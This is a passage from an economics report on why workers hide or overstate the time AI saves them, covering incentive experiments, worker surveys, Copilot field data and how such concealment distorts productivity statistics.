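The researchers later asked owners why they hadn't paid such a bonus themselves. The most common answer, from six of 18, was that workers would then expect more incentives in future. Cutters mostly said it was not their place to suggest how the owner should pay them.

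### Why revealing an AI method would cost more

The bonus in Sialkot probably worked under easier conditions than an employer would face with AI. The cutters didn't have to trust the owner, because the researchers promised the money and usually paid it directly, a third of it in advance. The owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation of why their cutters might be misleading them, which could account for some of the effect.

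The cutters also had little to lose in the long run, because with practice the new die was only slightly slower than the old one. Even so, one cutter turned the bonus down, saying it was "not worth all the tensions in future". A worker who secretly saves five hours a week with a chatbot has more to lose. In the earlier illustration, such a worker would want $5,750 even if they could keep the secret for only six months. That is more than a month's pay, which is about $5,200 at $30 an hour.

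Past secrecy makes disclosure harder too. Atkin and colleagues suspect the bonus would have worked better if they had offered it with the die, because some cutters had to contradict what they had been telling the owner for over a year. An office worker who has long let the manager believe the weekly sales report takes five hours has the same problem. An employer who offers a reward for faster methods should also promise not to ask how long people have been using them.

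### Faster methods at a phone factory

Workers also hide better methods when their pay doesn't depend on output. In *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three students who had grown up in China took jobs on the assembly lines of a huge mobile phone factory there without telling their coworkers that they were researchers. The other operators taught them "a ton of little tricks" for working faster, then warned them not to use the tricks in front of managers.

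One job was to put bar code stickers on small metal covers and fit the covers onto circuit boards. The official procedure was to fit each cover and then scan its sticker on the board. The operators instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, and one student estimated that the operators' way of applying them was at least four times as fast. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty, and when a manager came near, the operators went back to the official procedure and output fell.

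These workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they weren't protecting a piece rate. About 6 percent of operators left every month, so many would not have stayed long enough to suffer much from a higher target. The operators mostly said that explaining a better method to managers was too much trouble, or that they might be punished for breaking the rules. A training coordinator who had started as an operator said managers wanted proof of an idea's value, and "we don't have the kind of data they want".

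The ratchet effect may still have played a part, since the operators complained of rising targets and said they needed their shortcuts to meet them. But a bonus would not have solved the whole problem, because the operators also needed an easy and safe way to explain new methods. A bonus alone would also not be enough for an office worker who knows that a prompt works but can't prove it to the IT department.

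Bernstein then ran a field experiment that used curtains to give some lines a little more privacy. Their performance improved significantly, and the improvement lasted. Watching workers less increased phone production, but it brought managers no closer to learning the workers' methods.

### What workers share when AI can learn from them

AI gives workers another reason to hide a method, because a firm may be able to copy it without teaching it to anyone. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) describes new systems that package workers' practices and rules of thumb into "agent skills", which AI can use to do similar work. The prompts, template and checking routine behind the two-hour sales report could readily be packaged this way.

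*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested how workers respond to this danger in an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, recruited from an online survey platform in early 2025. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen half, the video also explained that employers can train AI on records of how people do their jobs, such as recordings of calls and screens. Participants then reported what they would be willing to share with their employer.

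| What workers were unwilling to share or accept | Not told about AI training | Told |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded demonstration of their skills | 12% | 15% |
| Detailed documentation of their work | 10% | 14% |
| Additional monitoring | 20% | 24% |
| Work-related messages on personal accounts | 18% | 24% |
| Work-related prompts from personal AI accounts | 18% | 24% |

The last two rows cover only workers who had such material, about 60 percent of the sample in each case. The prompts are the closest thing in the study to a hidden AI method, and three-quarters of the workers who had them were willing to share at least some, even after the warning. With the results combined, unwillingness rose by about a third. The separate results are less certain, and only the one for documentation is statistically significant by the usual test.

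These answers were about what people would do, but a newer version of the study used real money. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 people could earn a $10 bonus by letting AI developers use their past survey answers. Most of those who had seen the video about AI training accepted, but 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. In the 2025 draft, the corresponding figures were only 8 and 5 percent for a similar request about that day's survey, so the amount of withholding depends heavily on what researchers ask for and how.

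### Who owns the method

Cullen and colleagues also built a model of why workers hold back, and of who would have to own the records of their work for them to stop. In the model, a firm bargains with its workers over pay in two periods. What workers reveal in the first period trains an AI system. The firm can use that system in the second period to replace a worker who won't agree on a wage, so it no longer has to pay as much. If a worker produces θ, the AI would produce α in their place, and workers get a share γ of whatever the two sides gain by agreeing, then the wage in the second period is

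γ × (θ − α),

or zero if the AI is better than the worker. Suppose a worker produces $100 a day and gets half. Without AI, the wage is $50. If the worker reveals enough for the AI to produce $60, the wage falls to $20. The worker can foresee this and so reveals less, which also reduces output in the first period. In an extreme case where hiding knowledge costs nothing, workers reveal nothing and both they and the firm end up worse off than if AI did not exist.

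One solution is to let workers own the records of their own work and sell them to the firm. Roughly two-thirds of the workers asked liked this idea. In the model, it ends the secrecy because workers no longer lose by revealing what they know. But if ten people write the same kind of report in the same way, the firm needs only one person's records. It can ignore any worker who refuses to sell, so nobody can charge much.

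If the workers own the records jointly, the firm can't play them off against each other. When talks break down, it loses all the records and all the workers. The table gives the daily wage in the second period for identical workers whose records are interchangeable, if they have revealed everything they know:

| Who owns the records | AI alone produces $60 | AI alone produces $120 |
|---|---|---|
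| Nobody, because there is no AI | $50 | $50 |
| The firm | $20 | $0 |
| Each worker separately | $20 | $0 |
| All the workers jointly | $50 | $60 |

Only joint ownership gives workers a reason to want the better AI, but just 46 percent of the workers liked it, and it would be hard to arrange. Firms already hold years of recorded calls, documents and code, and would keep them if talks failed. Skilled workers would also want more than an equal share, which Cullen and colleagues acknowledge could divide a union.

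The model also suggests that an employer can buy an AI method cheaply when several workers know it. If ten colleagues know how to write the sales report in two hours, the manager has to persuade only one of them. A worker who expects a colleague to talk next month will value the secret at less than $22,500, and may accept $1,000 to talk first. The employer needs to offer a large reward only if a single person knows the method or the workers can trust each other to keep quiet, as the factory workers Taylor described tried to do.

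### Doctors who doubt that they will share the gains

Workers can also hold back gains without hiding anything. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who use an AI tool openly but don't reorganize their work around it. The main example is software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. A doctor can use it just to finish the paperwork sooner. But a clinic can see many more patients only if enough doctors change their appointment schedules for the booking system and support staff to change too.

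In the model, a doctor compares two ways of using the tool. Full adoption is worthwhile only if

doctor's share × gain from reorganizing > extra cost of full adoption + private benefit given up.

In an example with invented numbers, using the software only for notes saves a doctor three hours a week but adds one hour of hassle, for a net gain of two hours. Reorganizing the clinic around it saves the doctor two hours directly but adds three hours of hassle, for a net loss of one. The doctor therefore needs more than three hours a week from the clinic's wider gains to prefer reorganizing. If those gains could reach ten hours per doctor, a doctor who expects to receive a fifth of them will never reorganize. One who expects half will do so only after enough colleagues have changed for the gains to exceed six hours per doctor. Because no doctor wants to go first, they may all keep using the software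 only for notes.

Ercole argues that mistrust makes this worse. A hospital can promise to share the gains, but once the doctors have reorganized, it may be tempted to fill the extra time with patients. Doctors who expect this don't reorganize, so there are no gains to share and the hospital has no chance to show that it would keep its promise. Ercole advises building trust before requiring anyone to adopt the tool, and starting with whole teams instead of scattered individuals. Even a trial that later fails can help if enough people join, because it makes the next attempt less disruptive.

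Ercole does not test this theory with data. It may be too optimistic about doctors' willingness to reorganize, because it assumes that those who don't will get nothing from a better-run clinic. In practice they would probably get some of the benefits, which would make waiting for others even more attractive. Still, the model helps explain how an employer can know exactly who uses an AI tool and see little extra output.

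### Promises that workers can check

Amit Khandelwal, a researcher on the soccer-ball study, told Columbia Business School that to get the truth about new technologies, "you may need to make sure that workers share in the benefits". Whether that works depends on how much workers expect to gain from a promise to share.

Suppose an employer offers to let workers take home a share s of any time they save, and they believe there is a probability q that it will keep its word. If it doesn't, they get nothing. An hour of real time off is worth v to them, and an hour of hidden slack at work is worth h. If they could keep the secret for as long as the offer lasts, they gain by disclosing when

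q × s × v > h.

An office worker might value an hour off at $30 but an hour of pretending to be busy at only $10. If the employer offers to give back half the time saved, this worker should disclose it if they think the employer is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. Someone who works from home and already enjoys the hidden hours as time off worth $30 each would refuse even if they trusted the employer completely. Gain-sharing is therefore most likely to get workers to reveal the saved time they enjoy least.

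Shorter hours are one of the easier promises to enforce, because a contract can state them and everyone can see whether people go home at three on Fridays. But the employer could still assign extra work, such as a second report, during the shorter week. To prevent that, the agreement would also have to cover workload, which is much harder to write down.

Job guarantees are hard to check because workers can see a layoff but not the reason for it. This is the weakness of the guarantee at Eastern Illinois University. A promise of no layoffs for any reason for two years would be easier to enforce, but it would cost the employer more if business declined, and neither promise would stop managers from raising targets.

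Workers can trust a prize more if it depends on a test that anyone can check, as the bonus in Sialkot did. For example, an employer could offer $5,000 to the first person who produces a sales report of the usual quality in under two and a half hours and hands over the prompts. Somebody other than the manager should judge the quality and hold the money.

Private experimentation requires less trust, because managers can't raise a target in response to something they don't see. But most company chatbots keep logs, so the employer would have to give up the right to look at individual workers' logs. It would also need to give workers a reason to turn the saved time into output. Production targets gave workers at the phone factory that reason, but a worker who owes one sales report a week could spend the saved time on something other than work. A team bonus for extra output would help, as long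 as the employer doesn't raise the baseline every year.

A laboratory experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval suggests that workers who can't hold an employer to a promise may still have some protection if they can easily leave. Where changing jobs is difficult, a union contract is the closest substitute, because the union can take the employer to arbitration. The screenwriters' agreement fixes their AI rules until 2030, much further ahead than most managers can credibly promise anything.

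### A trial of incentives for engineers

A large trial now under way may show how workers respond to rewards for using AI. The AEA RCT Registry's *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption* (2026) describes an experiment at a multinational manufacturing firm that is introducing an AI assistant for engineers. The researchers, from Siemens, Harvard Business School and LMU Munich, planned to randomly assign about 1,500 teams, in equal numbers, to incentives for individuals, incentives for managers and teams, or no incentives. The incentives were due to run from February to April 2026, and data collection for another three months. The registry entry, last updated in February, contains no results.

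The main outcomes are how often engineers use the assistant, how many of its features they try and whether they keep using it. Rewards could raise all three by encouraging engineers to fill quotas, as the 200-query target did at the Chinese medical-device company. The researchers also plan to measure productivity, partly from software records such as the time between attempts to compile code. But they expect to detect only effects of about 6 percent or more, slightly above the 5.6 percent of hours that Danish software developers reported saving in 2024.

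None of the listed outcomes measures whether engineers tell their managers how much time they save. Engineers will, however, report whether they have taught colleagues to use the assistant. If, compared with the control group, individual rewards increase only use of the assistant while team rewards increase both use and teaching, that would suggest that engineers share methods when they share the benefit.

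## Where the saved time goes

Workers who save time with AI seem to keep some of it as slack and spend much of the rest on other work. Where nearly everyone uses AI, most workers say their employer now expects more of them. No study has tracked saved hours closely enough to show how much goes to each use.

The office worker whose sales report now takes two hours instead of five could spend the other three in several ways, and only some of them raise measured productivity:

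| What the worker does with the three hours | Does output per paid hour rise? |
|---|---|
| Reads the news at their desk | No |
| Writes a second report | Yes, if it helps the firm sell more or pay for fewer hours |
| Takes on a new task, such as designing the slides | Yes, on the same condition |
| Checks the chatbot's figures | No |
| Makes the same report better | Only if it wins sales, or if statisticians treat a higher price as better quality and not as inflation |
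| Goes home early and gives up the pay | Yes, because the firm gets the same output from fewer hours |

Slack isn't always hidden. A manager may know that the report takes two hours and not mind if the worker takes a long lunch.

Workers can also work longer even though AI saves them time. Suppose a weekly sales report takes five hours by hand and two with a chatbot, and the employer starts asking for three a week. The worker now spends six hours on reports instead of five, but can truthfully report in a survey that AI saved nine hours last week, because three reports by hand would have taken 15. In this job, hours rise if the employer asks for more than two and a half times as many reports.

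### Who saves the hours

The most detailed evidence on who saves time comes from a Northeastern University survey by Lazer and colleagues, which covered 38,375 American adults from June to August 2026, just over half of them workers. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Within that third, a group making up 9 percent of all workers reported saving eight hours or more, which accounts for over half of the total time saved.

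| Group of workers | Share who save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |

Most of the gap in time saved between education levels comes from whether workers use AI at all. Seventy-four percent of workers with a graduate degree use it at least monthly, compared with 30 percent of high school graduates. Among users, about 80 percent of those with a graduate degree and 67 percent of high school graduates save at least an hour.

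Savings also rise steeply with seniority, so some of the people who save the most time are the managers from whom other workers might hide their own savings. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour saved by household income, the top 10 percent of workers accounted for 68 percent of the total value. This method probably overstates some workers' share, because household income can include a spouse's earnings.

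Many employers must know that these people use AI. About a third of AI users had received formal training from their employer, and 83 percent of those trained saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of other users. By these figures, employers trained nearly 40 percent of the users who save an hour or more, though they may still not know how much time these workers save.

The survey used a nonprobability sample, meaning that people chose to join an online panel instead of being picked at random. Lazer and colleagues set quotas and weighted the answers to match the population on traits such as age, education and race. But weighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as comfort with technology, and neither can a large sample. The Real-Time Population Survey has the same weakness because it also draws on an opt-in panel.

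### Whether employers expect more

Lazer and colleagues also asked workers whether employers had expected more work since AI became available. Among those who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66 percent said yes, compared with 25 percent of those who said only a few people use it.

The ratchet effect predicts this pattern. When a whole office uses AI openly, managers can see that work takes less time and raise their targets. But employers who already wanted more output may have told everyone to use AI, in which case the higher expectations came first. Industry could also explain the pattern, since technology companies may both use a lot of AI and work people hard. A quarter of workers report higher expectations even where few people use AI, so some of the 66 percent would probably have faced them anyway.

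A better test would follow the same teams over time and see whether targets rise after managers learn how much time AI saves. If targets rise just as fast for teams that reveal nothing, employers are reacting to what they have heard about AI in general, and hiding the savings does not protect workers from higher targets.

Higher expectations don't necessarily lead to more work. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 Americans with computer-based jobs in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46 percent of AI users said they now had to handle more, but only 26 percent put the time they saved into extra tasks. Some of the others may have worked longer to meet the new demands, or failed to meet them.

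The consulting firm BCG (2026) reports that 42 percent of frontline employees who regularly use AI say it saves them at least a full workday each week, but 66 percent get little or no guidance on what to do with the time. More than half don't redirect it to "strategic work". Other work, such as answering customers' emails, is also useful to the firm, so this figure doesn't measure slack.

In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, some businesses in the bank's region reported that AI helps them produce more with their existing staff. These firms must be getting at least part of the time their workers save, but their managers can't know how much more time workers are saving.

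Part of the new work comes from AI itself. In *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), workers report that AI saves them 11 hours a week, but much of this time goes to rework, switching between tools and other hidden labor, according to a press release for the index. The AI company Glean sponsors the institute behind the index, and 11 hours is about five times the savings AI users reported in the Real-Time Population Survey in late 2024.

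### How much becomes slack

Bick and colleagues can't use the Real-Time Population Survey to measure how much saved time becomes slack, because a worker who saved three hours gives the same answer whether they spent them on other work or on the news.

In November 2024, AI users reported saving an average of 5.4 percent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, St. Louis Fed, 2025) uses this figure to estimate that AI could raise American productivity by 1.1 percent. It warns that the gain might not appear in the statistics, because workers whose employers don't know about the saved time may spend it on leisure at work. The paper has no data on how many workers do this.

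Bick expects this leisure to be temporary. In an interview for the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), Bick said firms will notice sooner or later and "are just going to expect more output".

If workers kept all their saved time as slack, industries that save more time with AI should not become more productive than others. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, compared the gains their model predicted for about a dozen industries with actual productivity growth since 2022 and found a correlation of 0.39. With so few industries, that correlation could easily be due to chance. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a similar comparison, in which each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with 2.7 points of extra productivity growth. Time savings can hardly cause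 growth almost three times their size, so these industries probably differed in other ways too.

The most direct evidence on slack comes from South Korea. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked workers how long they spent at work and how much of that time they worked, excluding breaks and idle time. AI users also reported how AI had changed the hours they spent on each of their main tasks, and how much they now produced, taking their output before AI as 100.

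Users' working time fell by an average of 3.8 percent, close to the 3 percent that Danish users reported saving. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a few cut their working time by more than 20 percent. One task typically accounted for about 70 percent of a user's savings, so an employer who timed the right task could discover most of the gain.

Suh and Oh found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers saved and the change in their output. They conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job.

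That conclusion relies too heavily on the correlation. Suppose AI lets two workers write reports twice as fast. The first writes the same number of reports in half the time. The second works the same hours as before and writes twice as many, so would tell a survey that AI saved them no time. In a survey of workers like these two, time saved and output would be negatively correlated, even though the second worker turned the whole gain into output. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that most of AI's gains became leisure.

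The answers about output are also odd. Thirty-six percent of AI users said they produced less than before they used AI. Some may have been struggling with new tools. Others may have misunderstood the question, since so many people probably wouldn't keep using something that reduced their output.

The breaks are better evidence. The share of time at work that AI users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. If these users had been actively working for 34 of the 40 hours, a 3.8 percent reduction of that time would be about 78 minutes, and leisure would account for about 40 percent of the time saved. The rest may have gone into shorter days, or people may have given inconsistent answers.

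Workers also seemed to value saving time more than producing more. A 10 percent time saving was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points in job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5, while a 10 percent increase in output was associated with a rise of less than 0.1. We would expect this if workers keep the benefit of an easier day but the employer gets most of the benefit of extra output.

Workers may take saved time as leisure simply because they like free time, rather than in response to the ratchet effect. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied people's internet browsing at home, where nobody sets them targets. Those who adopted generative AI spent much more time on leisure browsing and as much time on productive tasks as before.

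Surveys in which workers admit to personal activities, such as the résumé company's, where 47 percent did, are much weaker evidence because they show how many workers do this but not how much time they spend on it. The average across all workers would be about five minutes a week if each of the 47 percent took ten minutes, but more than two hours if each took five hours.

Such surveys also lack a baseline. People shopped and read the news at work long before ChatGPT, and someone who already did so for three hours a week may now attribute those hours to AI. To measure the change, researchers would need to compare AI users with similar non-users, or follow the same people from before they start using AI. Some workers will also deny taking time for themselves, while others may enjoy exaggerating it in an anonymous survey.

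### What computer records show

Microsoft ran a field experiment that avoids these problems by recording what people did in its software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. The experiment gave a randomly chosen group of them Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, meeting and document programs they already used. It ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and lasted six months for each worker.

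About 80 percent of the workers who got Copilot used it. In the second half of the experiment, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks they did.

The drop in work outside regular hours means some workers got part of the saved time back as free evenings or weekends. If they were salaried, their paid hours stayed the same. They weren't necessarily hiding anything, because a manager may not care whether staff answer email in the evening.

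We don't know what happened to the rest of the two hours. Dillon and colleagues could not see the content of anyone's work, so a worker who used the time to think through a difficult problem would look the same as one who went for coffee. The comparison workers could also use ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of adding Copilot rather than the full effect of AI.

An average change near zero can also hide opposite changes at different firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), another paper on Microsoft's experiment, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. If AI takes the notes, one team may skip the meeting and another may hold an extra one to discuss ideas. The paper also found that Copilot users created slightly more Word documents, though this doesn't necessarily mean they produced more useful work.

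Frequent AI users in a Gallup survey also said they now spend less time searching and writing (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Most reported no change in mental effort, so many don't seem to find their day much easier.

The monitoring company ActivTrak has a larger but less informative set of records, covering 163,638 employees from 2023 to 2025. According to TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026), the average workday became 2 percent shorter while weekend work rose by over 40 percent. Two percent of an eight-hour day is about 10 minutes, or 48 minutes over five days. The extra weekend work would cancel that out only if the average employee already worked about two hours every weekend. Total hours therefore probably fell slightly, but these changes over time are for all employees, so we can't tell how much AI contributed.

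### Evidence of longer working days

Other research suggests that AI makes people work longer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did the previous day in 15-minute intervals. The main sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology industry.

Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure to AI, measured by how closely descriptions of the job's tasks match the text of AI patents. They compared an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking with one three-quarters of the way up. After ChatGPT came out, the gap in working time between two such occupations widened by 3.75 hours per week. Over the whole period, greater exposure to AI in general went with 2.25 more hours of work per week, or about half that after accounting for lasting differences between occupations.

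The study measured exposure to AI, not use of it, so the people working longer may not have been the ones using AI. The diaries also end in 2023. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI during 4.1 percent of work hours in 2024, or about 1.6 hours in a 40-hour week. Even if people in exposed occupations used it more, it seems unlikely to have added almost four hours to their week a year earlier. Something else that affected office jobs in 2023, such as employers calling staff back to the office, may explain part of the increase.

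A diary can also record slack as work. Someone who was at the office from nine to six may write "work" for the whole period, even if they spent an hour reading the news.

*Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey in which heavy AI users spent up to 90 minutes more at work per day. The survey measures AI use, but people with too much to do have the most reason to try AI, so the long hours may have come first.

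Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, describes technology workers observed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The workers used AI, felt far more capable, and voluntarily worked longer. They took over tasks that used to belong to colleagues. Because AI made it so easy to start something, they also "slipped small amounts of work into moments that had previously been breaks", the opposite of what the Korean workers reported.

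### Why some workers slow down and others work longer

One reason for the difference may be how people are paid. Harford gives the example of a freelance programmer who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. The programmer can now afford to work less (the income effect), but each hour also earns five times as much, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). A worker on a fixed salary has no such reason to work more, because an extra hour earns nothing.

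Suppose four people write the same sales report and each saves three hours:

| How the employer pays | What the worker gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Fixed salary and fixed tasks | Extra work earns nothing, so slack is the best use of the time |
| $30 an hour | Going home early costs $90, so it pays to make the report last five hours |
| $150 per report | A second report takes two hours and earns another $150 |
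| Salary with a rising output target | Extra output protects the worker's job |

Slack should therefore be most common among people with a salary or hourly wage and a fixed list of tasks. Suh and Oh explain their Korean results the same way. By contrast, developers worked about one more day a month at the software company that ordered them to double their output.

Jiang and colleagues found that when many Americans began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in jobs where employers could use AI to monitor staff. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found no such increase among self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them. Hours also rose more where a few employers dominated hiring, since workers there can't easily leave if the boss demands more.

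The Microsoft experiment is better evidence than the time diaries of what AI does to an individual's day, because it assigned Copilot at random. But it would not detect one of the main ways AI could lengthen working hours, which is that an employer impressed by AI may raise targets for everyone. Dillon and colleagues compared people with and without Copilot, so if both groups worked more, the difference between them would stay the same. A comparison between occupations, like the one Jiang and colleagues made, can detect such a change, but its results also reflect everything else that happened to those occupations.

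Researchers could separate the two effects by giving AI to randomly chosen firms and recording targets, output and hours in every firm, with or without AI. If individuals save time but firms then raise their targets, hours should fall in the first few months and rise again later. Six months with Copilot may have been too short to see the later rise.

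## How concealment and overstatement distort productivity data

Survey estimates of AI's effect are too low if workers hide the time it saves them, and too high if workers exaggerate it. Official productivity statistics depend mainly on what workers do with the saved time.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer pays 100 workers for 40 hours a week each, and together they make 4,000 units. Half start using AI, which lets them do their usual week's work in 36 hours. The employer still pays everyone for 40.

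Together, the AI users save 200 hours a week. Each of them now makes 40 units every 36 hours, so if they spend all of the saved time working, they make another 222 units.

| What the AI users do with the 200 hours | Units made | Output per paid hour | Output per hour truly worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work all of them | 4,222 | +5.6% | +5.6% |
| Work half of them | 4,111 | +2.8% | +5.4% |
| Keep them all as slack | 4,000 | 0% | +5.3% |

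AI speeds up the work by almost the same amount in every row, but measured productivity growth ranges from zero to 5.6 percent. In general, if a share a of workers use AI, it saves them a fraction s of their week, and they keep a share k of that time as slack, then output per paid hour rises by

a × s / (1 − s) × (1 − k).

### False reports and lost output

When workers keep all the saved time as slack, the official figure of zero is correct. The employer paid for 4,000 hours and got 4,000 units. The other 222 units that workers could have produced in the saved time were never made, so better statistics could not detect them. But the zero is not evidence that AI can't speed up this work.

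Now suppose the AI users put all the saved time into output but tell everyone, including survey researchers, that they don't use AI. Productivity still rises by 5.6 percent, and the increase appears in the official statistics. But researchers will attribute it to something else, and the employer may credit a new manager.

Hiding the method can reduce output as much as slack does. If the AI users taught the other 50 workers and everyone worked the full 40 hours, the group would make 4,444 units, 11.1 percent more than before AI. Keeping the method to themselves limits the gain to 5.6 percent, even if they admit using AI and work all 40 hours.

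Exaggeration can also reduce output if the employer believes it. Suppose the AI users say they save eight hours a week instead of four, and the employer cuts their paid week to 32 hours. The employer expects output to stay at 4,000 units, but it falls to 3,778.

### Growth in the wrong year

When workers hide the time AI saves them and give it up later, the statistics show the gain as growth in the wrong year. Suppose the 50 workers start using AI in 2025 and keep the saved time until 2027, when their managers find out and raise targets enough to use all of it. Measured productivity doesn't change in 2025 or 2026, then jumps 5.6 percent in 2027. An economist might credit the jump to the AI models released that year. A forecaster might expect the growth to continue, although the workers have no more saved time to give up.

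Something like this could happen to the American economy. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.25 percent over the next three years, compared with 1.4 percent across all four countries. American workers reported that AI was already saving 2.2 percent of all work hours by the second quarter of 2026. If workers were keeping most of that time as slack, the executives' forecast could come true without any improvement in AI. The two numbers are probably similar by coincidence, since the executives were forecasting sales per employee and the workers were estimating hours.

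### Which way each kind of data errs

| Kind of data | Why AI's effect may look too small | Why it may look too large |
|---|---|---|
| Worker surveys | Users deny using AI or understate the time it saves | Users misjudge or exaggerate the time it saves |
| Employer surveys | Managers don't know about the use or the slack | Executives want to look up to date |
| Usage logs | Workers use personal accounts | Workers fill quotas |
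| Experiments | Keen users refuse to work without AI | Researchers train people and pick tasks that suit AI |
| Official statistics | Slack counts as hours worked | Growth has other causes, including old slack |

### Worker surveys

In the illustration, AI users who keep all the time they save as slack save 200 of the group's 4,000 hours, so a perfect survey would show a saving of 5 percent. If a third of the users denied using AI, the survey would show 3.3 percent. If they all admitted it but overstated their savings by half, it would show 7.5 percent. If both happened, the errors would cancel and the survey would show the correct 5 percent, so a plausible total doesn't prove that people answered honestly.

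There is some evidence for both errors. Students seem to have underreported their AI use, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

A change in honesty can also look like a change in AI use. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of workers who use generative AI for their job rose from 31 percent in late 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Greater honesty could explain the whole rise if the true share was 45 percent all along and about a third of users denied using AI in 2024, but none did in 2026. That is very unlikely, because firms also reported a steep rise over the past year. But if admitting AI use has become less embarrassing, true growth is somewhat slower than the growth measured in the survey.

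Surveys of workers also disagree. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve household survey from October 2025 found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, while Bick and colleagues' figure for that quarter was 41 percent. If the lower figure were right and each user saved the same amount of time, the national estimate of time saved would be about 64 percent too high.

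One possible reason is that people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. Yan (2025), in *What the Data Really Say About Americans' AI Use*, warns about this and reports results from a panel designed to include people whom online surveys often miss. Yet 42 percent of the workers on that panel used AI at work at least sometimes, more than the 35 percent in Bick and colleagues' survey that spring. The panel's question covered all AI, not only the generative kind, and such differences in wording may matter as much as who answers. Gallup's figure for February 2026 was higher still, at half of all employees, but it includes people who use AI only occasionally over a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

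### Employer surveys

Managers can't report slack they don't see, so the survey misses AI's effect when workers hide the time it saves. If the AI users in the illustration secretly work the extra hours instead, the survey still misses the effect, because their manager will see output rise by 5.6 percent but won't credit AI.

Much of the gap between worker and firm surveys of AI use has explanations other than workers hiding their use or managers missing it. In the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of workers said they used generative AI, while only 20 to 22 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used any AI. The business rate had reached 24.6 percent by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

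Most importantly, the Census Bureau counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000. Allen shows that firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's data that 40.7 percent of these large firms used AI by October, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees. Weighting the rate for each firm size by its number of workers gives an overall rate of about 34 percent.

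The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10 to 17 percent when the Census Bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it for production. Applying that ratio to the United States predicts a rate of 45 percent for October 2025, so the new question may still miss many firms that use AI. However, the ratio can't hold everywhere, because it would put total use above 100 percent if more than a fifth of firms used AI in production.

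The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". The rate barely changed, going from 24.6 percent to 24.2 percent and then to 25.0 percent. A few firms may still have misunderstood the question.

Some people who answer surveys for a firm don't know what its staff are doing. Allen reports that 10 to 11 percent of the businesses said they did not know whether they used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only about a tenth of businesses responded to the bureau's special AI survey of late 2025 and early 2026.

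That special survey also asked whether workers at the firm used generative AI. The firms that said yes employed 41 percent of workers, the same as the share of workers who told Bick and colleagues that they used it. But not everyone at those firms uses AI. If 60 percent did, those users would make up only 25 percent of all workers. The remaining AI users, who are 16 percent of all workers and about two in five AI users, would have to work at firms that reported no use or for employers the survey didn't cover, such as government agencies.

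By contrast, in the executive survey that Allen used, firms that use large language models employ 54 percent of the workforce. If three-quarters of the people at those firms used AI, they would account for all 41 percent, with no hidden users. So the amount of shadow AI we infer depends on which employer survey we trust and on the share of workers at these firms who use AI, which nobody has measured well.

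The gap is wider in Germany. For *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in 2024 and found that 64 percent used AI tools. Surveys of German workplaces put AI use between 10 and 25 percent. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main tool. The others were not necessarily hiding their use, since a manager may know that staff use a free chatbot.

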